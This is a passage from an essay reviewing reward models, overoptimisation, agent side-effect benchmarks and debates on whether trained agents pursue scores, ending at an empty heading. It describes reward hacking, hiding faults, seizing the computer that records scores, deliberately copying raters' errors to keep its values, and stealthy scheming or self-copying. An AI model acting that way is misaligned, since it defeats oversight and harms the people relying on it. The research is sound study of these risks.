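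The broad principle also leaves the judge to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model fills in the principle's meaning from its training data and so may favour the perspectives best represented there, which developers may find hard to detect before release. A general rule does not settle whose values to use, and it makes the answer harder to see. Specific rules are easier to check but cover fewer cases.

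*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) applies the same principles to robots. It uses "Do what is best for humanity" as a one-rule constitution for comparison with its own, and adapts Kundu and colleagues' nine wordings into a longer one. These are instructions for choosing actions rather than a reward model. They are also harder to apply, because a robot told to avoid any harm must first predict what its movements will do, whereas Kundu and colleagues' judge only had to choose between two finished texts.

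### Tests that rank answers

General reward models for text also score answers to any kind of prompt. Researchers test them mostly by checking whether they rank a good answer above worse ones. The original RewardBench has 2,984 cases covering chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench has 1,327 cases and tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small differences in content but not to differences in style.

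*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, with 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Its prompts come from people and had not appeared in earlier tests, which makes it a better check on unfamiliar material. It also offers more than two answers at a time, so guessing succeeds less often. The paper notes that it is hard to tell which benchmark best predicts how useful a reward model will be, because that depends on what the model is used for.

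Some judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking an answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares such judges on five of the six groups of cases in RewardBench 2, leaving out the ties group. It uses 100 cases from each group to develop the judge and tests on the remaining 1,263, so the test cases are new examples of the same kinds of question.

Like Kundu and colleagues' comparisons, all of these benchmarks measure how well a reward model ranks answers, which differs from judging outcomes in two ways. First, their material is text, so a reward model could do well on the safety cases without being able to tell what a program will do to a computer. Second, each case compares answers to a single prompt, so a reward model could get every case right and still score a poor answer to one prompt above an excellent answer to another. This does no harm when a developer only wants the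 best of several answers to the same prompt, but it would matter for a penalty, which needs one scale for every task.

### Side effects in office work

Tests of agents that act on computers check what the agents changed. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark that counts any change the user did not authorise, ran 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and about half of those runs affected somebody outside the organisation. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

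Ambiguous requests explain much of this. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agents were told to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of such runs they went ahead without asking. The benchmark sets no goal for some ambiguous tasks and automatically counts those as completed. On the clear tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of how often a task classifier would miss such a change.

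*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports rapid improvement on a similar benchmark of 690 office tasks. In 2024, the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused harm in 1.9%. Part of this gain comes from changes to the benchmark and to the way agents use its tools. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. A fairer comparison, using only models run under the 2026 rules, still shows a more than tenfold fall in the rate of harm, from 22.3% with GPT-4-turbo to 1.9% with Claude Fable 5.

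Claude Fable 5 now fails rarely, but in Styles and Miller's own results it did damage on about 13 of the roughly 16 tasks it failed. This contradicts their claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

They also conclude that capability and safety improve together. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, however, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The results probably differ because the benchmarks use different tasks. WorkBench compares the final state of its simulated office with a correct one, so an agent that fully understands the request will also leave everything else alone. When a request is ambiguous, the agent also needs to show restraint.

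Both benchmarks score outcomes with an answer key for each task rather than a learned reward model. They measure how much damage agents do, but they don't test whether a reward model would detect it.

### Judging a whole piece of work

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice such damage. The models acted as judges and received an instruction and a recording, in screenshots and actions, of somebody carrying out a task on a computer. The recordings covered 112 applications, and half had more than about 120 steps. The judges had to decide whether the work satisfied the instruction and, if not, what kind of mistake it contained. Of the tests of learned judges described here, this one comes closest to testing how well they judge outcomes, although the judges could see only what had appeared on the screen.

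To obtain realistic failures, Lù and colleagues asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves following each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions, so that each recording showed competent, complete work on a slightly different request. In one recording, the person finishes a project-management job and also posts an update to a channel for all staff, which the swapped instruction did not ask for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this recording, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

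On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 71.8% of the good work and rejected 90.0% of the bad. This gives an average of 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average on the easier part was 92.6%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model, did worse with search tools, scoring 70.4% on the harder part when it had to search and 77.6% when it received the whole recording at once.

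Side effects were the hardest kind of mistake to name. GPT-5.5 identified them correctly in 24.1% of cases, and no other judge exceeded 12.1%. For failures to do the main job, GPT-5.5's figure was 77.7%. But GPT-5.5 rejected recordings with side effects far more often than it gave the right reason. In the harder part, it wrongly accepted about 30 of the 301 bad recordings. Even if all 30 contained side effects, it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 recordings that did, or 72%.

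A judge only has to notice that something went wrong if the reward just separates good work from bad. To set a graded penalty, it must also tell side effects from misunderstandings. Lù and colleagues define a side effect as something that creates cost, risk or cleanup, while a misunderstanding takes only a short correction. A judge that mistakes a side effect for a misunderstanding would set too small a penalty.

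These failures are near misses that people recorded, so the figures may not hold for the mistakes that agents usually make. Lù and colleagues also did not measure how often independent human reviewers agree, which makes it hard to say how close 80.9% is to the best possible result.

In one of their control experiments, Qwen 3.6 27B received the recordings without the instructions and classified about 99% of them as successful, whether or not they matched the request. The model was asked to judge success, which has no clear meaning without a request, so the experiment does not show that it would overlook a deleted folder or a leaked file, which few people want whatever they have asked for. An announcement to all staff, however, may be exactly what one user wanted and an embarrassment to another. An outcome-value model can score it correctly only if the description of the outcome includes what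 the user asked for, and the model then has to interpret requests as well as value their results.

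## Optimising an agent against the model

On the harder recordings in AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 accepted about 72% of the good work and 10% of the bad. The people who made the recordings were not trying to fool it. Suppose GPT-5.5 reliably accepts certain kinds of bad work, and developers train an agent on its verdicts. An agent that did good work of every kind would be rewarded about 72% of the time, while one that did only those kinds of bad work would be rewarded every time. Training would favour the bad work, even though GPT-5.5's benchmark score would not change.

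A fixed test measures a reward model on outcomes chosen in advance. Training an agent against the model changes the outcomes the model has to score, because the agent learns to produce outcomes the model overrates as well as good ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that a fixed test can miss disagreements between reward models. They trained sets of 25 reward models on the same human preferences between summaries, varying only the random seeds. The largest models agreed with people on 71.4% of new comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when one model picked the best of several summaries, it scored its choice significantly higher than models with different pretraining did. Given 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time. The human comparisons did not determine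 how to score the outputs that optimisation would find.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Overoptimisation means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to pick the better answer in each pair of answers to written instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to copy these choices. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

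They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of log(P/P₀)

Here P is the probability of an answer under the optimised policy, P₀ is its probability under the starting policy, and the average is over the optimised policy's answers. If the two policies are the same, the divergence is 0. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the starting policy's answers has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 for 60,000 answers.

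With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

- Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation improves quality at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5, where the gain in quality is 2.5. The gain is back to zero at d = 10, and it is about 1.9 at both d = 2.5 and d = 7.5. In the experiments, the small model's own score rose roughly in proportion to d, so it would be about three times as high at d = 7.5 as at d = 2.5, and a developer who watched only that score would see no sign that quality had fallen. These values make the arithmetic easy, but real curves can turn down much sooner. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n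 would take about 200 billion answers, while Gao and colleagues saw quality fall within their limit of 60,000.

On the reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to zero at about d = 7.4. Whatever the coefficients, the peak comes at 37% of the distance at which quality returns to zero, compared with 50% for best of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula does more than summarise the data. β also fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems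 that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Independent, normally distributed errors, the kind the commenters discussed, waste some of the optimisation but never make quality fall, so the fall in quality suggests that the reward model's errors were of a different kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

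### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Beyond that, more data improved the results, but they found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

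where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. When K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the comparisons have taught the reward model. When K is large, the comparisons run out first, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, after fitting a slope and a constant. This term rises by only 40% over the whole range, and doubling it from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the close fit suggests, because log M without the square root fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. But both versions imply that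 developers can't expect to remove overoptimisation just by collecting more labels of the same kind.

Leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

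All of these curves describe text quality as another model judges it. Using a gold model makes the measurements possible, but it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A gold model may also have exploitable errors. *Correlated Proxies* does not include a comparison with a language model trained directly on its gold model, having found that enough optimisation could exploit the gold model too.

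### Limiting how far the agent moves

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

score − c × log(P/P₀)

A larger KL penalty coefficient c keeps the policy closer to behaviour like that in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve true quality at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

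Stopping early helps only if developers know when to stop. In an experiment they can watch the gold score, but in practice they would have to keep collecting human judgements. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL limit at around log(pM), where p reflects how widely the comparisons apply across prompts, but nobody knows p for a real set of tasks.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that, under the starting policy, an error above t has probability 1/t³ for large t, so an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A new policy could behave as before 99% of the time and produce such an error in the other 1%. This would add at least 10 to its average score,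 but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.15.

The policy could instead produce an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts. This would again add at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.0024. By making the exploit rarer and more extreme, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. If true value isn't heavy-tailed, the policy ends up no better than the one it started from. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same two changes would each require a KL divergence of about 10, so the penalty would discourage them.

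The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for text. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a language model looked close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed. A search for unusually high-scoring text found only small gains on extremely unlikely passages. Producing the best passage 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

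This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues could measure only the scores, not the errors. Light tails are also not enough on their own. They prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true value if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true value. Since Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think it was probably independence.

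Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the scores, but a cap can misrepresent what people value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose reward would not depend on the size of any gain or loss beyond the cap. An outcome-value model with capped scores would have the same problem with disasters. If a house fire already got the lowest score, a fire that spread to the whole street could not score any lower.

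### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust outcomes that the models score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. It combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows how each rule scores three invented answers.

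| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploits one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Exploits all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Taking the mean ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer, but the other two rules do not. None of the three rules detects an error that all five models share.

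Coste and colleagues tested the rules on text with a gold model, and in some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation. With the mislabelled data, the ensembles scored about 75% above the average for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

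Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preferences. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining, but agents still found errors that every member shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy became too brief, and those trained for quality became too wordy. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. The labels probably explain part of the difference from Coste and colleagues' result. Random mislabelling affects each comparison separately, whereas people's preferences contain regularities that all the models can learn.

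An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, but its members can share a network to reduce this. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models. However, sharing a network is likely to make the members' errors more alike.

The cautious rules are a practical form of pessimism. They resemble scoring outcomes by the lower end of a confidence interval, but use disagreement among reward models as a rough substitute for a calculated interval. However, reward models can agree about an outcome because they all misunderstand it in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that uncertainty calculated from the limited number of comparisons doesn't account for what the models inherited from pretraining.

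Pessimism also doesn't help when a harmful outcome looks familiar. A cube solver with a hidden transmitter may look like thousands of ordinary programs, so every reward model would score it highly. Pessimism might also lower the score of a good but unusual program. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score can reduce performance for this reason, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than their other ways of combining scores.

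### Fresh labels during training

If a reward model fails because the agent's outputs have changed, developers can ask people to judge the new outputs and then retrain the model. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents already suggested that early labels alone were not enough. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

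R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives no gain at d = 7.4, while four rounds over the same distance give a gain of about 5.1. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Even then, retraining does not recover the effort that optimisation wastes on random errors, since the number of rounds, k, doesn't affect α.

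*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of relabelling on a text benchmark. Overoptimisation generally fell with each round, and training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy each round was more reliable but limited how far optimisation could go.

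The labels again came from a gold model whose standards never changed. When human raters relabel, some of the agent's latest outputs may mislead them, which is the problem Tyre's static labelling was meant to avoid. Developers therefore have to choose between labels that don't cover the agent's new behaviour and labels that the new behaviour may have distorted. Careful labelling would help, such as letting raters run a program for a week before judging it, but each round would take much longer.

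### Judges that accept empty answers

Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that a general-purpose language model used as the judge can accept answers with almost no content, or rate a polished, confident answer above a correct one. These findings concern text, and how often these errors occur depends on the judge and its instructions.

A judge that occasionally makes this mistake may still do well on a test, because few ordinary answers are empty. During training, however, an agent can easily exploit the mistake, because an empty answer takes no skill to produce. Developers can add empty answers to the judge's training data and label them as failures, but this only fixes exploits they already know about. A superficial report on a long piece of work is much harder to recognise as a failure than an empty answer is.

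### Effects on a simulated world

*Correlated Proxies* is closer to the concerns behind an outcome-value model, because most of its experiments measure what an agent does to its surroundings. In a traffic simulator, an agent controls a few cars among many human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, but the agent trains on average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The agent learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so cars on the motorway moved faster while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

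A language model optimised too hard against a reward model may produce nonsense, which anyone can recognise. Blocking the ramps is harder to recognise as an exploit because it is a competent plan, and somebody who watched only the motorway would think it had worked.

Average speed is a proxy of the looser kind described earlier, and r is its correlation with the true reward under the base policy. The researchers say reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. They propose limiting how much the agent changes both the actions it chooses and the situations it reaches. Limiting changes in the situations matters when small changes in the actions add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time can drive a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

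They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average of P/P₀ − 1. Here P and P₀ are how often the agent and the base policy reach a situation and take a particular action in it. The χ² divergence has no logarithm, so it penalises very unusual behaviour much more. The heavy-tailed exploit with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

If G is the gain in true reward over the base policy and g is the gain in the proxy, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, then

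G ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.8. The true reward must then have risen by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If the proxy had risen by less than 1.2, the formula would not guarantee any improvement.

The table gives the true reward in three of the simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

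| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in traffic, glucose and pandemic control. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the first two, but only 11% in pandemic control. The ordinary KL penalty worked well in traffic control but had almost no benefit in the other two. For chatbots that give a single answer, limiting situations is equivalent to limiting actions, and the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty.

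These figures are for the best of several penalty weights, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer would have to estimate r from human ratings of the base policy's behaviour, and any mistakes the raters share would make the estimate too high. The three simulations also used hand-written proxies, so the results show how to limit an imperfect reward in a changing world but do not test a learned outcome-value model there.

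Like impact penalties, limits on divergence do not require anybody to recognise Y. Suppose the base policy hides a transmitter in one program in a billion. If an agent hid one in every hundred programs, that alone would produce a χ² divergence of about 100,000, even if the reward model could not detect the transmitter. Hiding one in every million programs would add only about 0.001. Such a limit therefore works well against an exploit that has to be frequent to raise the average score, but gives much less protection against an agent trying to send a signal for reasons of its own, which may need to succeed only once.

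## Whether the trained agent would pursue what the model scores

Suppose developers had an outcome-value model that overcame the earlier difficulties. It would receive a full record of each outcome, its labels would reflect what people want, and optimisation would find no outcome that it badly overrated. The training algorithm would still use only the model's scores to adjust the agent's network. As Christiano pointed out to Yudkowsky, training for X can produce an agent that aims at something else, and this applies even when X is human value.

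### Barnett and Yudkowsky

MIRI's essays had stressed how hard it would be to specify what people want in a form a machine could use. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, argued that MIRI had overestimated the difficulty of this part of the problem. He thought recent language models were real progress towards a function that scores how good a state of the world is. He restated the argument in 2024, after Yudkowsky added the note to his essay about wishes.

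Barnett had in mind a transparent function that people could rely on to judge particular outcomes, whereas a system that merely understands people might not give usable verdicts on them. He claimed that developers would then only have to get an AI to care about this one function, which would be easier than getting it to care about something as complex as human value. The function might be very complicated inside, but a reference to it would be simple because developers could connect it to the AI directly.

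Neither man doubted that an AI could understand or predict human values, and Barnett said that he had never accused MIRI of doubting it. Even so, people often take that to be the subject of the dispute.

Yudkowsky's objection was about getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that are rated highly. He wrote that a perfect device for rating outcomes might simplify some approaches but wouldn't make any of them practical, since "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything". He added that a function has to exist physically before an AI can respond to it. If the function is a person pressing a button, an AI that investigates what controls the button will find that it can get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button.

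Barnett answered that this assumed supervision would fail. He expected the supervisor to stay in control nearly all the time and to judge the AI's outputs accurately. His reasons were that evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and that developers can use tools without goals of their own to help with evaluation and monitoring. He also said he was making only the narrow point that rating outcomes could have turned out easier than MIRI suggested, even if getting an AI to adopt the ratings as its aim was still hard. Yudkowsky replied that these supervision schemes came years after his essay, and that he had many disagreements with them.

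Barnett's narrow point is good, though the learned judges tested so far make errors that an agent can learn to exploit in training. His confidence in supervision is harder to accept for hidden harms such as the cube solver's transmitter.

Another participant in the debate, who sided with Yudkowsky, gave a reason to expect that an AI would come to understand human values more easily than to care about them. False beliefs make an AI worse at its work, so training tends to correct them, but being less moral does not make it worse at astrophysics. A critic answered that developers decide what training rewards. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct lowers an AI's reward as much as a false belief does. The participant replied that training responds only to conduct. An AI that wanted only more digits of pi, and believed that pleasing its developers would help it get them,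 would earn the same reward as one that shared the developers' aims.

### Three possible aims

An agent might exploit a reward model's mistakes without wanting to seize Yudkowsky's button, or vice versa. The invented scores below are for an agent that finds a fault in a server.

| What the agent does | True value | Score from the intact reward model | Number that training records |
|---|---|---|---|
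| Repairs the fault | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hides the fault | −6 | 9 | 9 |
| Takes over the computer that stores the scores | −50 | −50 | 100 |

An agent that aims at what people value repairs the fault. An agent that aims at a high score from the reward model hides the fault, and one that aims at the recorded number takes over the computer that records it.

A better reward model would score the hidden fault at −6, and the agent that aims at the verdict would then repair it too. The agent that aims at the recorded number would behave the same however much the model improved. But as long as that agent cannot reach the computer, it behaves exactly like the one that aims at the verdict, so training cannot distinguish between them.

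### Aiming at the ratings

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth distinguished the concepts an AI uses to understand the world from the concept its planning aims at. He thought an AI would probably form a human-like concept of happiness without any labelled examples, because the concept would help it understand people. But he doubted that training on human ratings would make the AI's planning aim at that concept.

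His reason was that raters make mistakes. Wherever the ratings and people's happiness differ during training, an agent that aims at high ratings gets more reward than one that aims at happiness. If they differ in one case in a hundred, the two agents get the same reward in the other 99, so training favours the one that aims at high ratings overall.

What the agent does later depends on what it takes the ratings to be. If it takes them to be the opinion of an imaginary person looking at a few snapshots of the world, it would perfect whatever appears in those snapshots and use everything else as it liked. If it has the actual raters in mind, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. If it has the software entry in mind, it might fill the database with thumbs-up ratings.

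Tyre objected that developers would put such plans into simulated tests and penalise them heavily. Wentworth replied that an agent with a good model of its training would know that its ratings come from real raters outside the simulation. They would give it a bad rating for trapping the simulated raters, so it would refrain. After training it would meet the real raters, and by the same reasoning it would use the suits. This agent doesn't need a long-term plan to deceive anyone, since it only ever tries to get a good rating for its current action.

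Tyre then asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters knew everything. Wentworth thought it roughly would, because training would no longer favour the ratings over happiness. But training would not favour happiness either. An agent that wanted happy people and one that wanted ratings indicating happy people would behave identically until a new situation made those aims conflict, so other influences, such as which aim is simpler, would determine which agent training produced. Barnett's ideal function is much like an all-knowing rater, so a perfect outcome-value model would remove Wentworth's main reason for expecting the wrong aim without ensuring the right one.

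### Generalising, but not too far

Tyre's best reply was about the order in which an agent learns things. Early in training, the agent doesn't clearly understand who rates it or how. It learns that particular things are good or bad, and "don't hurt the humans" is much easier to learn than a detailed model of the rating process. The simpler aim might gain influence first and keep some of that influence later.

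An agent that already cared about not hurting people, and later came to understand its training, would have a reason to stop training from changing that, and might even try to. Tyre imagined such an agent deliberately copying the raters' mistakes so that training wouldn't change its values, then acting on those values once it was deployed. He admitted that he had talked himself into a bizarre scenario.

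He also noticed that his hope requires the agent to generalise, but not too much. Suppose raters penalise stabbing someone, shooting someone and freezing someone in carbonite. The agent should conclude that violating a person's bodily autonomy is bad. If it generalises too little, it learns not to stab people with pine-handled knives but treats a birch-handled knife as a clever way round the rule. If it generalises too far, it explains all the penalties as the output of a certain rating process. It then follows its model of that process even where the model conflicts with the plain lesson of an example, and each further penalty only improves its model of the raters.

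Wentworth expected more capable systems to generalise too far. He argued that people act on a mix of instincts and deliberate planning, but an AI is generally intelligent roughly to the extent that it works by modelling the world and planning towards a concept. He acknowledged that this depends on how the AI becomes generally intelligent. Tyre was less sure, because GPT-4 was already fairly general and he guessed that it worked more like many overlapping rules of thumb.

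Tyre also offered a hopeful example from evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave many of them a strong desire for status. They pursue status successfully in careers their ancestors could not have imagined. So an abstract aim can survive a large change in circumstances without becoming the goal of the process that produced it. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and Tyre acknowledged that he might have decided what counted as the target after seeing the result. By the end he largely accepted Wentworth's argument as a good guess about systems that nobody has built.

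### Turner on what reward does

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes the idea that reward naturally becomes an agent's goal. He describes reward as changing the agent so that it becomes more likely to take certain actions in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever helps it recognise rubbish and throw it away.

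The robot may later work out that the button causes its reward. If it pressed the button itself, this would reinforce pressing the button, and it would then stop clearing up rubbish. The robot would foresee this, and because it has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people generally resist short-circuiting their own reward systems for the same reason.

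Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't show that they will pursue reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee the best possible policy don't show that real agents will pursue reward either, because they require far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

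This reply works best when the reward model is accurate. If good scores always accompany good outcomes, training rewards pursuing either one equally. If some outcomes score well without being good, as in Wentworth's argument, training favours pursuing the scores. A more accurate outcome-value model could therefore improve what the agent comes to pursue, as well as the scores it receives.

Turner's claim is also narrow, because he calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. He has since stressed that a model which writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests has found an unintended solution, and need not be pursuing reward. For the cases in the table above, his argument gives reason to doubt that the agent would take over the computer, but much less reason to doubt that it would hide the fault.

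Turner limited his 2022 argument to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without the agent planning from a learned model of the world. One critic objected that such an algorithm could still produce a network that plans to get reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. This prior knowledge weakens Tyre's hope that simpler aims will form before the agent knows about raters, although a language model also already knows about not hurting people. As evidence for his original view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

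### Byrnes on rewards for visible behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, thinks agents learn the wrong lesson from most reward functions, whether or not they care about reward itself. His *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward in use fits this definition, and so does an outcome-value model. With such a reward, there is no way to punish an agent for lying rather than for getting caught.

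As a made-up example, an agent gains 2 points for breaking a rule and loses 10 if it gets caught. Overseers catch 90% of careless violations but only 5% of careful ones. A careless violation then loses 7 points on average, while a careful one gains 1.5, so training discourages carelessness and reinforces stealth. Raising the penalty to 50 makes the careful violation lose points on average too, but violations that overseers catch less than 4% of the time still gain points.

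Byrnes expects the resulting agent to pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm undetected. His main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power. He argues that this plan could raise almost any kind of reward, because money and power would help with almost any goal.

Developers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave and penalise the agent for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the doors open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because he has learned from the punishments which attempts fail but has not become content with prison. This is a good argument against relying on traps to remove a desire. But the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him, so the example does not show that training would create a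 desire to escape.

Like Tyre, he expects an agent to fool a reward model as readily as it would fool people, so he doesn't think collecting more labels would help either. A penalty for unfamiliar outcomes would make the model harder to fool but would also block original solutions. He also doesn't expect agents to favor "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" just because it is simpler. Current systems easily learn exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

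Christiano has suggested making the reward model smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes grants that this could stop an agent from moving gradually from small evasions to large ones. He still thinks the assistants would miss some violations and so teach the agent to avoid detection.

His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He acknowledges that the argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find the strategy that would get the most reward. He also applies it mainly to future agents that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. Today's chatbots got most of theirs from predicting human text, which also teaches them much about how people behave.

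### The reply to Silver and Sutton

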